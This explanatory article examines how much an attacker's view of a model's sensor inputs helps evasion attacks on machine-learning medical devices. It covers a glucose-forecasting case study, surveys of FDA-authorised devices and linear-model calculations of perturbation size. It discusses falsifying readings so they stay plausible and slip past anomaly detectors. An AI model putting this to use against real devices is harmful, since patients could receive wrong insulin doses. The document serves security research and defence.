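# How what an attacker can observe of a model's sensors affects the efficiency of inference-time adversarial attacks

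## What an attacker can see, change and know

Adversary observability is how much of a machine-learning model's input an attacker can see during an attack. It matters for systems that combine several sensors, such as medical monitors and industrial plants. An attacker who gets into one device or radio link may see all, some or none of the readings that reach the model, and may be able to falsify different readings from the ones they can see.

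Reading a sensor's output and falsifying it are separate abilities, though the literature often merges them. Much of that literature concerns image classifiers, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that attackers are commonly assumed, often implicitly, to change the model's input features directly, such as the pixels of an image. An attacker who edits an image already has it, so the question of what they can read rarely arises. It does arise when a model takes input from a dozen sensors from different makers, because an attacker who can falsify one may not be able to read the others.

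### A glucose app as a running example

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a layout for an app for people with diabetes. A glucose monitor on the body sends readings over Bluetooth to a phone. The phone passes them to a model on a cloud server, together with meal times, carbohydrate intake and past insulin doses, and the model predicts the patient's glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app uses the prediction to work out an insulin dose, which it displays or sends to a pump.

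The ML engine is the trained model, and each stream of values it receives, such as glucose level or carbohydrate intake, is an input channel. A sensor measures glucose, for example, while the patient may type in carbohydrate intake. Because the channels reach the engine by different routes, a weakness in one route does not necessarily expose the others.

*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 devices with machine learning by December 2024, including d-Nav, which predicts insulin doses. As of mid-2025, the automated systems that drive insulin pumps directly did not yet use machine learning. Some used model-predictive control, a related technique that researchers expected to incorporate machine learning soon.

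### Attacks on a trained model

An inference-time attack, or evasion attack, changes a trained model's inputs to make its output wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts it with poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training.

Write the true readings at one moment as a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one number per channel. The attacker delivers

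x′ = x + d, with dᵢ = 0 for every channel i outside W.

Here d is the perturbation, the difference between the false reading and the true one, and W is the writable set, the channels whose values the attacker can change before the model receives them. The false reading x′ must also stay within some allowed range to be believable, since anyone would recognize a glucose value of 5,000 as false.

What counts as a wrong output depends on the attacker's aim. With the glucose app, it might be a prediction of high glucose when the true level is normal. In factories and waterworks, the attacker often wants to conceal an abnormal event by making a detector classify the readings as safe. Researchers then measure detection recall, the share of abnormal moments that the detector flags, so lower recall means better concealment.

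Sensor data also arrive in sequence. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) gives the attacker milliseconds per time step and does not allow them to go back over a longer recording afterwards. The attacker can therefore use the readings received so far, but not later ones.

### Five resources

The first resource is live read access, the ability to see a channel's current value. R, the observed set, contains the channels an attacker can read. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) proposed a model of attackers that keeps R and W apart, which makes it one of the clearer frameworks for this question. However, its R covers both whether the attacker knows that a feature exists and whether the attacker can get its exact value. Here, only access to current values counts as live read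 access.

Write access is the ability to change a channel. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) observe in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* that eavesdropping alone cannot disrupt a system. An attacker can write to a channel without reading it, but then does not know the size of the perturbation. For example, an attacker who overwrites the glucose channel this way knows the value that the model receives, x′, but not the true value, x. Channels that the attacker cannot write also influence the prediction, and Suciu and colleagues warn that they can sometimes cancel the effect of the altered ones. A false high glucose reading may move the prediction very little if the model also receives a true record of a large insulin dose.

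An attacker may also have recordings of past data. The simplest way to use them is a replay attack, in which the attacker plays back readings from a quiet period, such as the same hour on the previous day. This requires no knowledge of the model. The attacker can also use recordings to train an estimator, a model that guesses unseen channels from seen ones, and this is the main reason to treat recordings separately from live reading. An attacker with a good archive may need less live access than you would expect from the size of R.

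Most of the field calls an attacker strong or weak according to how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. These labels don't specify which sensor values the attacker can read. An attacker with a perfect copy of the glucose model may not know what the patient ate, and one who can read every value on the phone may know nothing about the model.

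The last resource is feedback, which is what the attacker learns from the model's outputs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, grades feedback from least to most: no interactive access, the predicted label alone, the confidence scores of the few most likely labels, and the scores of all labels. In an industrial plant, the attacker may get no feedback, because a trial input could set off the alarm.

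Published lists of attacker capabilities tend to leave out the ability to see a model's current input. Vassilev and colleagues name six capabilities, including control of the test data and the ability to query the model, but not this one. They add that access to data an attacker cannot modify may still be crucial for stronger white-box attacks, but they class this access as knowledge. *SoK*, an earlier survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), puts access to a model's input and output in a single column of its table of attacks. *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (2020) covers an attacker's knowledge of the data distribution, the system's architecture, the output labels and the model, but not of the patient's current readings.

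Control theorists were tidier. Teixeira and colleagues write the attack at each time step as a function of what the attacker knows about the system and the data gathered so far. Extended to all five resources, their formula becomes

d = g(x_R, H, K, F), with d zero outside W,

where x_R stands for the live values of the observed channels, H for recordings, K for knowledge of the model and F for feedback. The effect of observability is then the effect of enlarging R while W, H, K and F stay as they were.

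### Two attackers who differ only in what they read

Suppose two attackers each control the link between the glucose monitor and the phone. Attacker A can also read the phone's other data.

| Channel | A can read | B can read | A can change | B can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose level | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carbohydrate intake | yes | no | no | no |
| Insulin dose | yes | no | no | no |

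Both can send exactly the same false readings. If A does better, it is because A picks a better moment or a better value.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks*, the 2019 paper on industrial detectors, describes the same pair. One attacker taps all the traffic that reaches the plant's central monitoring system but can falsify readings from only one substation. The other has taken over a substation and can read and falsify only that substation's readings. If the substation is the same, both attackers can falsify the same readings. An attacker who has compromised the central system itself can read and change everything, so comparing that attacker with either of the others would mix the value of seeing more readings with the value of being able to change more of them.

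### Measuring a perturbation

Suppose three channels have true values of 120 mg/dL for glucose, 50 g for carbohydrates and 4 units for insulin. The channels use different units, so an experimenter first scales them, for example by dividing by 400 mg/dL, 100 g and 20 units. The scaled reading is x = (0.30, 0.50, 0.20). An attacker could falsify it by raising glucose to 168 mg/dL and leaving the other channels unchanged, which changes the scaled reading by d = (0.12, 0, 0). Another way is to raise glucose to 144 mg/dL and carbohydrates to 58 g, which gives d = (0.06, 0.08, 0).

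| Measure | Glucose only | Glucose and carbohydrates |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation count (L0): channels changed | 1 | 2 |
| Overall distance (L2): √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Largest single change (L-infinity) | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The glucose-only perturbation makes fewer changes than the two-channel one but is larger by both measures of size, so the phrase "fewer or smaller changes" is ambiguous. Scaling also affects which change in the two-channel case is largest. In raw units it is the 24 mg/dL change in glucose, and after scaling it is the change in carbohydrates.

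An attack that changes few pixels can still change each of them by a large amount. Papernot and colleagues describe an algorithm that changed an average of 4% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits and made the model output a chosen wrong digit 97% of the time. That percentage doesn't limit how much each pixel changes.

When a model reads a time series, an attacker's changes can be counted by channel or by value. If the model takes in an hour of glucose readings at five-minute intervals, the glucose channel contributes twelve values, and an attacker who falsifies three of them has changed one channel but three values. Counts from two experiments are comparable only if they use the same unit.

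The success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. If the attacker tries at 200 moments and the model wrongly predicts high glucose at 130 of them, the rate is 65%. Because this model outputs a number, counting successes requires an agreed threshold for "high".

### What "efficient" means

Attack efficiency relates success rate, the number of channels changed and the size of the change. Attackers can be compared on one of these only when the other two are equal. If attacker A succeeds 80% of the time by changing two channels and attacker B succeeds 70% of the time by changing one, we can't tell which is more efficient, because B might overtake A if allowed a second channel. If both can change one channel by at most 0.12, their success rates are comparable. We could also fix the success rate and the number of channels, then compare the size of the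 change each attacker needs.

According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), some papers report the success rate at a fixed perturbation size and others report the median perturbation size an attack needed to succeed, which makes their results harder to compare.

Fixing a single perturbation size can also mislead. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly against the permitted size of the perturbation. The curves for different models can cross, so their ranking can depend on the size chosen. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, moving away from the usual reference size under L2 shifted 17 defended models by at least five places in the ranking. The paper ranks defences, but the same problem applies to ranking attackers. If the permitted size were large enough, both A and B would succeed every time, and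 the results would not show the value of A's extra reading.

A fair comparison of attackers caps their search effort, usually measured in queries to a model, as well as the number and size of the changes they make. Each attacker should also run a method suited to the readings available, because a poor search misses small perturbations that would work. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong attack to use the model's confidence in its top label, and it mostly did worse than an existing attack that used the label alone. The extra information can't have caused this, since an attacker is free to ignore it; the adapted method used it poorly. An experiment on observability can likewise underestimate the value of extra readings if the attacker who has them runs a method that uses them badly.

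### The other meaning of "observability"

In control theory, observability is a property of a system and its sensors, with no attacker involved. The sensors measure the system's hidden state s as y = Cs plus noise, where the matrix C describes what they pick up. The system is observable if a sequence of measurements is enough to recover s. A linear system with n state variables that evolves as sₖ₊₁ = Asₖ is observable if and only if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

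A train on a straight track has two state variables, position and speed. If the speed is constant, a position sensor is enough to determine both, because two readings one second apart give the speed. A speedometer alone cannot determine the position, because its readings do not depend on where the train started.

Adversary observability is the degree to which a particular attacker can read the system's channels. If the channels in R make the system observable in the control-theory sense, an attacker who also knows the dynamics can work out much of what the unread sensors would show, and so gains less from reading them directly.

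### The claim and its test

Elnawawy and colleagues claim that an attacker who observes more of a system's sensor values crafts false inputs more efficiently, succeeding more often with the same number of perturbations or fewer. To test this, one would compare two attackers who target the same model, can change the same sensor values and have the same budget, but observe different sets of sensor values.

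## Case studies and surveys of connected medical devices

In a single paragraph on the glucose app, Elnawawy and colleagues argue that an attacker who can falsify glucose readings on their way to the phone would become more efficient by also seeing the commands that the app sends to the insulin pump. An analyst who examines the pump alone would rate a flaw that only exposes those commands as low risk, but Elnawawy and colleagues conclude that the same flaw is high risk in the whole system.

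They don't explain in that paragraph how the pump commands would help, but elsewhere they give two mechanisms. First, an attacker who can read meal times, carbohydrates and the latest insulin dose from the phone can keep false glucose readings within what the patient's body could produce, so that the app accepts them. A false peak that looks ordinary an hour after a recorded meal may look suspicious in the middle of the night. Second, an attacker who tests candidate readings on a model has to fill in every channel to get a prediction, and the tests are more accurate if the other channels hold their true values.

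Plausibility matters only if something checks the readings, such as a range limit or an anomaly detector, but search matters either way. However, an attacker could guess the values of the unseen channels, so the benefit of reading them depends on how inaccurate the guesses would be.

### The papers cited beside the claim

Elnawawy and colleagues write that most known attacks on ML engines require the attacker to observe and change at least some of the input values. They cite 15 papers, but these support the statement less than a reader might expect from that many citations.

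More than half of the 15 papers on the list concern images, so they can't separate the value of seeing the input from the value of being able to change it. *SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI*, by Chang, Liu and colleagues, describes two of them. Ma and colleagues ran white-box attacks on classifiers for five sets of medical images. Mangaokar and colleagues built Jekyll, which turns a patient's chest X-ray or retinal photograph into one that shows a disease of the attacker's choice. Of two other papers on the list, one is about poisoned training data for chest X-ray models, and the other is about gradient inversion, which reconstructs private training images from the updates that hospitals share when they train a model together. Neither concerns false readings at inference time. Only one of the 15 papers is about insulin doses.

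At least one cited paper, *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019), shows that an attacker doesn't always need to see the current input. It studied one attacker who can access a heart recording and another who may not be able to, and who prepares a disturbance from other recordings instead. In simulation, this disturbance also worked well on recordings that weren't used to design it. Even so, seeing the current input may well help an attacker.

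### The glucose case study

In their 2024 paper, Elnawawy and colleagues simulated an attack on a glucose forecaster. The app they had in mind, Dreamed Advisor Pro, uses a confidential algorithm, so they substituted a published model by Rubin-Falcone and colleagues. The model is a bidirectional long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence of readings in both directions and carries information from one step to the next.

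The data came from the 2020 part of OhioT1DM, a public dataset of people with type 1 diabetes. It covers six patients for eight weeks, with readings about every five minutes, or roughly 10,000 training samples and 2,500 test samples per patient. Six models were each trained on one patient's data, and a seventh was trained on data from all six. Without an attack, the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, averaged about 18.3 mg/dL across the seven models.

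In terms of the five resources, the attacker had:

- live read access to the other channels, including carbohydrate intake and insulin doses, through a compromised phone
- write access to the continuous glucose monitor's readings only, and not to finger-prick results, carbohydrates or insulin doses
- no knowledge of the model's structure or parameters, and no access to its training data
- feedback, because the attack software ranked candidate readings by the model's loss, a score of how far its prediction was from a given target

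The software was the Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (URET), a general tool for testing models. It applies permitted changes to a true input, scores the results and keeps the promising ones. Elnawawy and colleagues state that the attacker needs to read the other channels to score the results.

They required false readings to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL when the patient was fasting and between 180 and 499 mg/dL two hours after a meal. The lower limits are the thresholds for high glucose in each state, and 499 is the highest value in the dataset. A true reading of 90 mg/dL therefore has to rise by at least 35 mg/dL when the patient is fasting and by at least 90 mg/dL after a meal, even if a smaller change would have fooled the model.

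An attack succeeded if the model predicted high glucose when the true level was normal or low. The table gives the patients with the lowest and highest success rates.

| True glucose level | Patient | Success while fasting | Success after a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 (lowest) | 67.4% | 44.2% |
| Normal | 5 (highest) | 100% | 97.9% |
| Low | 3 (lowest) | 72.4% | 28.0% |
| Low | 5 (highest) | 100% | 100% |

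Elnawawy and colleagues attribute the higher fasting rates to the smaller changes that fasting attacks require. An attacker who may make larger changes usually does better, but the fasting threshold is also lower, which probably explains the result. A fasting prediction counts as high once it passes 125 mg/dL, while a prediction after a meal has to pass 180 mg/dL. They hypothesize that results differed between patients because a richer history gave some patients a model that was harder to fool.

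### Read access never varied

Every success rate in the table is for an attacker who can read the other channels, including insulin doses, which carry much the same information as the pump commands in the original argument. The case study didn't include an attacker who can falsify the same glucose readings but can't see meals or insulin. The paper argues that observation makes attacks more efficient, but without that comparison its experiment doesn't test the claim.

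The results don't settle the "equal or fewer perturbations" part either. Elnawawy and colleagues report success rates and prediction errors, but not how many readings the attacker changed, how far each one moved on average, or how long an attack would have to last.

Until someone tests an attacker who sees less, we can only guess where the results would differ. For patient 5, the informed attacker almost always succeeded. A much cruder attacker, who always sent the same high value, might have done almost as well, because the permitted range runs up to 499 mg/dL and recent glucose helps predict future glucose. If so, the extra channels added little for this patient. For patient 3 after a meal, the informed attacker failed 72% of the time when glucose was low. Something other than missing information must have limited that attack, such as the model, the permitted range or the search method.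 The results in the middle of the table, around patient 2, leave the most room for observation to make a difference in either direction.

### Later experiments by the same group

The group has since used the same kind of attacker in two papers on defences. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) added the six OhioT1DM patients from 2018, for a total of 12. The attacker again falsified only the glucose monitor's readings and read the other channels, this time explicitly to make the false data plausible. The paper aimed to find which patients' data are best for training an anomaly detector, a separate model that screens readings before they reach the forecaster.

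Their results matter here mainly as a warning about experimental design. Attack success varied widely between patients, even though every attacker could read and change the same channels. In the 2024 figures, the gap between patients reached 72 percentage points, for low glucose after a meal. A study comparing an informed attacker with a less informed one therefore has to test both on the same patients, or it could easily mistake differences between patients for an effect of observation.

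*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to two hospital datasets, MIMIC and PhysioNet CinC, with models that predict death and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The attacker falsified one channel in each dataset: glucose in OhioT1DM, pacemaker rate in MIMIC and heart rate in PhysioNet CinC. The attacker could read other channels to make the false value consistent with them, for example by choosing a heart rate that fits the patient's blood pressure.

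This is a better setting for the plausibility mechanism than the 2024 case study, because the false readings have to get past a detector. One of the detectors, MAD-GAN, learns how channels normally move together over time. You would expect it to catch an attacker who can't see blood pressure more often than one who can, since an attacker who can't see it might send a heart rate that doesn't fit the blood pressure. A detector that looks at each channel separately would give the informed attacker no such advantage.

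*ROAST* doesn't report that comparison, and the attacker's read access stayed the same throughout its experiments. Its five research questions concern the detectors: whether training on all patients lowers recall, how much selective training raises it, what happens to precision (the share of alarms that are correct), how much training time selective training saves, and whether selective training works against other attacks. On average, selective training raised recall by 16.2% against the black-box attack and by 3.93% against the white-box one.

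It is also unclear how much the attacker gained from reading the other channels. The listed attack settings give each falsified channel its own range, such as 120 to 140 beats per minute for heart rate, with no explicit rule tying heart rate to blood pressure. The attacker is also unaware of the detector and does not try to lower its anomaly score. An attacker who knew about the detector would have a stronger reason to read the other channels.

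### What other studies let the attacker see

Outside this group, healthcare AI researchers tend to specify what attackers know about the model and what they can change, but usually leave the reader to infer what attackers can see at the moment of the attack.

In *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, Newaz, Haque and colleagues simulated a system of eight medical devices that supply ten vital signs. A classifier uses these signs to sort patients into 11 states, such as sleeping, stroke or abnormal oxygen level. They don't list access to live readings among the attacker's capabilities, but the attack algorithms they used start from a true input and alter it, so the attacker must be able to see that input or have a good substitute for it.

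They also removed devices and found that attacks became less successful. The best success rate was 14.59% with one device removed, 12.24% with two and 8.23% with three. This doesn't show whether the attacker's ability to read devices had a large effect or none, because removing a device takes away a channel the attacker could read, a channel the attacker could change and an input to the model, all at once. The best attack algorithm also changed, from Carlini & Wagner to HopSkipJump, when the third device was removed.

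Mitra and colleagues define their attacker as one who exploits a third-party device or a network connection to inject false data while the model is running. Their definition doesn't specify which other readings the attacker can see. In their worked example, on the insulin-dosing software d-Nav, a single flaw lets the attacker both intercept and alter glucose data on one wireless link. Mitra and colleagues don't discuss what a second channel would add.

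The survey by Chang and colleagues suggests why so few people have asked how an attacker's view of a model's sensors affects attacks. They compared 101 papers on the security and privacy of healthcare AI with 3,162 articles from medical journals. In the security papers they identified five attacker capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of test data, the ability to query the model, and access to explanations of its outputs. Control of test data is the closest to write access, but none of the five is the ability to read live inputs. Image diagnosis accounted for 41.1% of the research, while prediction of disease risk, which often combines many kinds of patient data, accounted for about 2%.

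Chang and colleagues also sort attackers by identity, including patients, clinicians, companies that host models, insurers and criminals. This could be a useful starting point for a theory of read access, because these people would see very different things. A patient knows what they ate, a nurse may see the whole chart, and a stranger who taps one radio link sees one sensor. However, the survey uses identity to work out an attacker's motives, capabilities and knowledge of the model, and doesn't specify which channels each attacker can observe.

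*Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 bench test that comes closer to a real device. The researchers placed a commercial glucose monitor in a stream of sugar solution whose concentration followed a virtual patient's blood glucose. The monitor sent its readings to OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller that uses predefined equations rather than a learned model. When the researchers falsified the readings to make them higher, the average gap between reported and true glucose grew from 3.6% to 18.8%, and the controller recommended more insulin. Monitors typically shut down when readings change abnormally fast, but this one kept working.

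As described, this attack doesn't involve reading meals or insulin doses. Controlling the glucose channel was enough to change the dose, at least for one virtual patient and one meal, repeated three times. The result shows that an attacker may be able to do harm without the extra readings, although an attacker who had them might have achieved the same with smaller changes. Bird and colleagues take the conventional view that passive attacks, in which the attacker only listens, mainly threaten privacy. The 2024 paper argues against that view, but neither group measured how much listening adds to an attack that also changes data.

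### Reviews of authorised devices

In their 2024 paper, Elnawawy and colleagues reviewed 20 of the 521 devices with machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by late 2022. They covered 13 of the 15 medical fields on the FDA's list, split the sample evenly between standalone software and software sold with its own hardware, and included devices for both hospitals and homes.

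They identified the type of algorithm in 14 of the 20 devices from the manufacturers' public summaries and made a best guess for the other six. They then searched for published attacks on each type of algorithm and for known weaknesses in the equipment that supplies its input. They estimated that wrong outputs from eight of the devices could be fatal, including a heart-rhythm analyser, an insulin-dose predictor and a monitor for use in spinal surgery.

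Elnawawy and colleagues found known weaknesses in compatible sensors or other equipment for nine devices and found none for four others. The remaining seven don't use sensors from other manufacturers, although several rely on Bluetooth or the internet. The researchers caution that a published attack on a type of algorithm doesn't prove that a particular device is vulnerable.

The review included weaknesses that would let someone eavesdrop or inject false data, but its results don't show which of these each weakness allowed. They therefore can't be used to work out how often an attacker could read a channel without being able to change it, and the argument about pump commands depends on that difference. The results do show whether an attacker has to be nearby or could act over the internet, which is useful for judging how likely an attack is.

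Mitra and colleagues later reported that 11 of 15 devices were vulnerable to false data. By December 2024 the number of authorised devices had nearly doubled since 2022, and about 76.5% of them were for radiology. Most authorised devices therefore take images as input, so partial observation is less of a concern for them. Glucose and heart monitors make up a small share of the total, but many patients use them at home, with equipment from several makers and no continuous medical supervision.

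Records of actual harm don't supply the missing evidence. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse-event reports for machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% injuries, and the most common named problem was poor image quality. They also found two security recalls of insulin pumps. One involved remote-control accessories and affected more than 90,000 users. The other covered more than 64,000 pumps whose settings an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to change. Both recalls concerned flaws in control of the pump, which are a more direct danger than exposure of its commands.

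In 2024 Elnawawy and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real attack on a glucose management system. The papers from 2025 and 2026 describe recalls, security advisories and laboratory demonstrations, but no confirmed attack on a patient's glucose system. Ordinary faults show how false readings can harm patients. Bird and colleagues cite a recall of glucose sensors from one production line that gave falsely low readings and were associated with 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths.

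### Why scoring one flaw at a time misses combinations

Manufacturers usually assess security risks by listing the known flaws and rating each one. This works if the flaws are independent, but it can fail when one flaw makes another more useful. For example, a flaw that only lets an attacker read data might make the write access they already have elsewhere more useful.

Two imaginary glucose apps have the same two flaws. One lets an attacker read the phone's data, and the other lets them falsify glucose readings. The figures below are invented.

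| Flaws available to the attacker | Success against app 1 | Success against app 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the phone | 0% | 0% |
| Falsify glucose | 40% | 78% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

An analyst who scores the read flaw alone rates its risk of causing wrong doses as zero in both apps, because reading can't change a prediction. That score is nearly right for app 2 but seriously wrong for app 1, where the flaw doubles the attacker's success.

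In both apps, an attacker who sees more succeeds more often, but that alone doesn't justify moving a read-only flaw from low risk to high. Whether the move is justified depends on how often the attacker succeeds without the extra reading, which is shown in the middle row. The glucose case study provides figures only for the bottom row. In app 1, closing the read flaw would halve the success rate even if the glucose link stayed open. Closing it in app 2 would barely reduce the success rate, so the manufacturer should focus on repairing the glucose link.

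Elnawawy and colleagues examined several established methods for such assessments and found all of them inadequate for connected devices, though for different reasons:

- STRIDE, from Microsoft, sorts threats into six categories. An exposed insulin dose belongs under information disclosure and a falsified glucose reading under tampering, and there is no category for the two together.
- DREAD, also from Microsoft, rates threats by factors such as potential damage and the number of users affected. Elnawawy and colleagues object that it can't accurately distinguish an attacker who only accesses data from one who also manipulates it.
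- Failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method, examines how individual components fail. It gives little insight into how a flaw in a glucose meter affects the model's prediction.
- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of software flaws. Their main complaint here is about something else: it gives a loss of service in a glucose system the same rating as one in a web application, where the consequences are much milder.

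Assessing every combination of flaws is hard because ten flaws form 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations of any size. The manufacturer of an app also doesn't know which equipment a patient will connect. Dreamed Advisor Pro worked with nine models of continuous glucose monitor and every approved ordinary glucose meter, and each patient adds their own phone. One patient may have a phone that leaks data, another may have an insecure monitor, and a third may have both, which is the dangerous combination.

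Mitra and colleagues propose tools that analyse the system as a whole. An analyst draws a diagram of the devices and the data that flow between them, and a tool called SAM prompts a language model to describe how an attacker could use a known flaw to cause a wrong treatment. This improves on scoring a pump in isolation, because the analysis traces the flaw's effects through to the patient. However, each request to the language model names only one input device and one known vulnerability, so a read flaw in the phone and a write flaw in the glucose meter would be in separate requests. The combination of these two flaws, on which the 2024 argument is based, would appear only if the language model suggested it unprompted or an analyst changed the request to include both.

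Many manufacturers are not yet at the stage of addressing this problem. In the 2024 review, more than 80% gave no information about their security assessment or used an inadequate method. Mitra and colleagues put the share at over 65% of devices in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because the two figures may not cover the same devices, but Mitra and colleagues also found that recent summaries mention security assessments more often, whereas none did until 2014.

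FDA guidance has changed since the 2024 paper criticised it for concentrating on connections between devices and IT networks. The agency issued new cybersecurity guidance on 27 June 2025 and has already replaced it with *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which covers design, labelling and the documents manufacturers should submit before a device goes on sale. AAMI (2026), the US association for medical instrumentation, announced in March that the FDA had recognised its report on security threats specific to machine-learning devices. A 2025 FDA draft on devices with AI, as Mitra and colleagues summarise it, lists data leakage and model evasion as separate risks. More guidance may follow, since Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

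## Mathematical analysis of what an extra observed sensor is worth

None of the glucose studies compared an attacker who reads the other channels with one who doesn't, but for a simple model we can calculate the difference. The simplest useful model is a linear score, which multiplies each channel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ.

Suppose the model predicts high glucose when the score reaches a threshold t. The true readings x give a lower score f(x), and the attacker wants to raise it to t. The margin, m = t − f(x), is how far the score has to rise. The attackers compared below all know the weights, so they differ only in which sensors they can read.

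### The smallest change that crosses the threshold

An attacker who can change only the channels in the writable set W raises the score by the sum of aᵢdᵢ over those channels, and this sum has to be at least m. Write a_W for the list of the writable channels' weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can't exceed ‖a_W‖₂ × ‖d‖₂, where ‖a_W‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and ‖d‖₂ is the overall distance (L2). Therefore

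smallest L2 size = m / ‖a_W‖₂, with dᵢ = m aᵢ / ‖a_W‖₂².

The attacker changes each writable channel in proportion to its weight. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the same formula for the case where the attacker can change every channel.

If the attacker instead wants to keep the largest single change (L-infinity) small, the best plan is to move every writable channel by the same amount, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. A change of c in each channel raises the score by c times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖a_W‖₁, so

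smallest L-infinity size = m / ‖a_W‖₁.

Both formulas divide the margin by the dual norm of the weights. A lemma in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) extends the rule to every Lp norm with p ≥ 1. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the same duality gives the best direction for a small attack on a nonlinear model.

With invented weights of 0.8 for scaled glucose and 0.6 for scaled carbohydrates, and a margin of 0.12, the figures are:

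| Writable channels | Smallest L2 size | Smallest L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose only | 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.150 | 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.150 |
| Glucose and carbohydrates | 0.12 / 1.0 = 0.120 | 0.12 / 1.4 = 0.086 |

An attacker who loses write access to a channel needs a larger change to the input, even if they can see every channel. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that if an attacker can use only k randomly chosen directions out of n, the smallest L2 change that fools the classifier grows by a factor of about √(n/k). An attacker limited to 1% of the directions therefore needs a change about ten times as large. Sensor channels are not random directions, but the formula above gives exactly the same factor when all the weights are equal.

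Losing read access has a different effect. The margin is

m = t − (weighted sum of the seen channels) − (weighted sum of the unseen channels).

The unseen values affect the margin m but not a_W, which sets the direction of the attack. An attacker who can't see the insulin dose still knows that glucose and carbohydrates should rise in the ratio 4 to 3, but not how far to raise them. If insulin has a weight of −0.5 and its scaled value is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the margin is 0.32 instead of 0.12, and an attacker who planned for 0.12 fails.

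A channel that the attacker can overwrite but not read adds no uncertainty to the final score, because the attacker chooses the value the model receives.

### A worked example with one writable sensor

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. To succeed, the attacker must raise the score by an amount that varies from moment to moment and follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The attacker knows this distribution. All of the variation comes from one sensor, which the attacker may or may not be able to read. The attacker can falsify a different sensor with a weight of 0.5, so raising its reading by 1 raises the score by 0.5. The attacker wants to succeed at least 95% of the time.

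A blind attacker has to prepare for a bad case. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. The Stanford lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* give the general form of this rule. The attacker therefore raises the score by 2 + 1.645 = 3.645 every time, which requires moving the reading by 3.645 / 0.5 = 7.29.

Another attacker sees a signal that has a correlation of 0.8 with the unseen part, perhaps from a related sensor. Given this signal, the unseen part has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The attacker estimates the required rise from the signal and adds a safety margin of 1.645 × 0.6 = 0.987. The estimate averages 2, so the average change is 2.987 / 0.5 = 5.97.

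An attacker who sees everything needs no safety allowance. They move the reading by exactly twice the required rise, or leave it alone in the roughly 2% of cases where the score is already over the threshold. The average move is about 4.02, and the attack always succeeds. To match the other attackers' 95% success rate, this attacker could skip the 5% of moments that require the largest moves, which would lower the average to about 3.61.

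| What the attacker sees | Average change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the unseen part | 7.29 | 95% |
| A signal with correlation 0.8 | 5.97 | 95% |
| Everything | 4.02 | 100% |

A rough estimate of the unseen sensor helps the attacker only a little. A signal that has a correlation of 0.5 with that sensor lowers the average change from 7.29 to 6.85, while one with a correlation of 0.95 lowers it to 5.03. An attacker who relies on an estimator, as in experiments on wearable sensors, therefore needs an accurate one.

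In this example, more information lets the attacker make smaller changes, but it may not increase how often the attacker succeeds. Suppose no attacker may change the reading by more than 4, and a change of 4 raises the score by 2. The blind attacker always makes the largest permitted change and succeeds at half of all moments. The fully informed attacker also succeeds at half, because at the other moments no permitted change is large enough.

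If the attacker can choose when to act, the informed attacker can wait for moments when the required rise is 2 or less and never fail under the same cap. The blind attacker still fails half the time. Over a day they cause the same number of wrong outputs, but the informed attacker sends about half as many false readings. Whether Elnawawy and colleagues' claim about success rates holds here depends on whether we count successes per attempt or per moment.

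### Several sensors with capped changes

Now suppose the attacker can falsify several sensors, each with weight 0.5, but can move each one by at most 2. Each altered sensor then raises the score by at most 1. In a typical case, the required rise is 2 and the signal indicates that value. The blind attacker aims for a rise of 3.645 and so has to alter four sensors. The attacker with the signal aims for 2.987 and alters three, while the fully informed attacker alters two.

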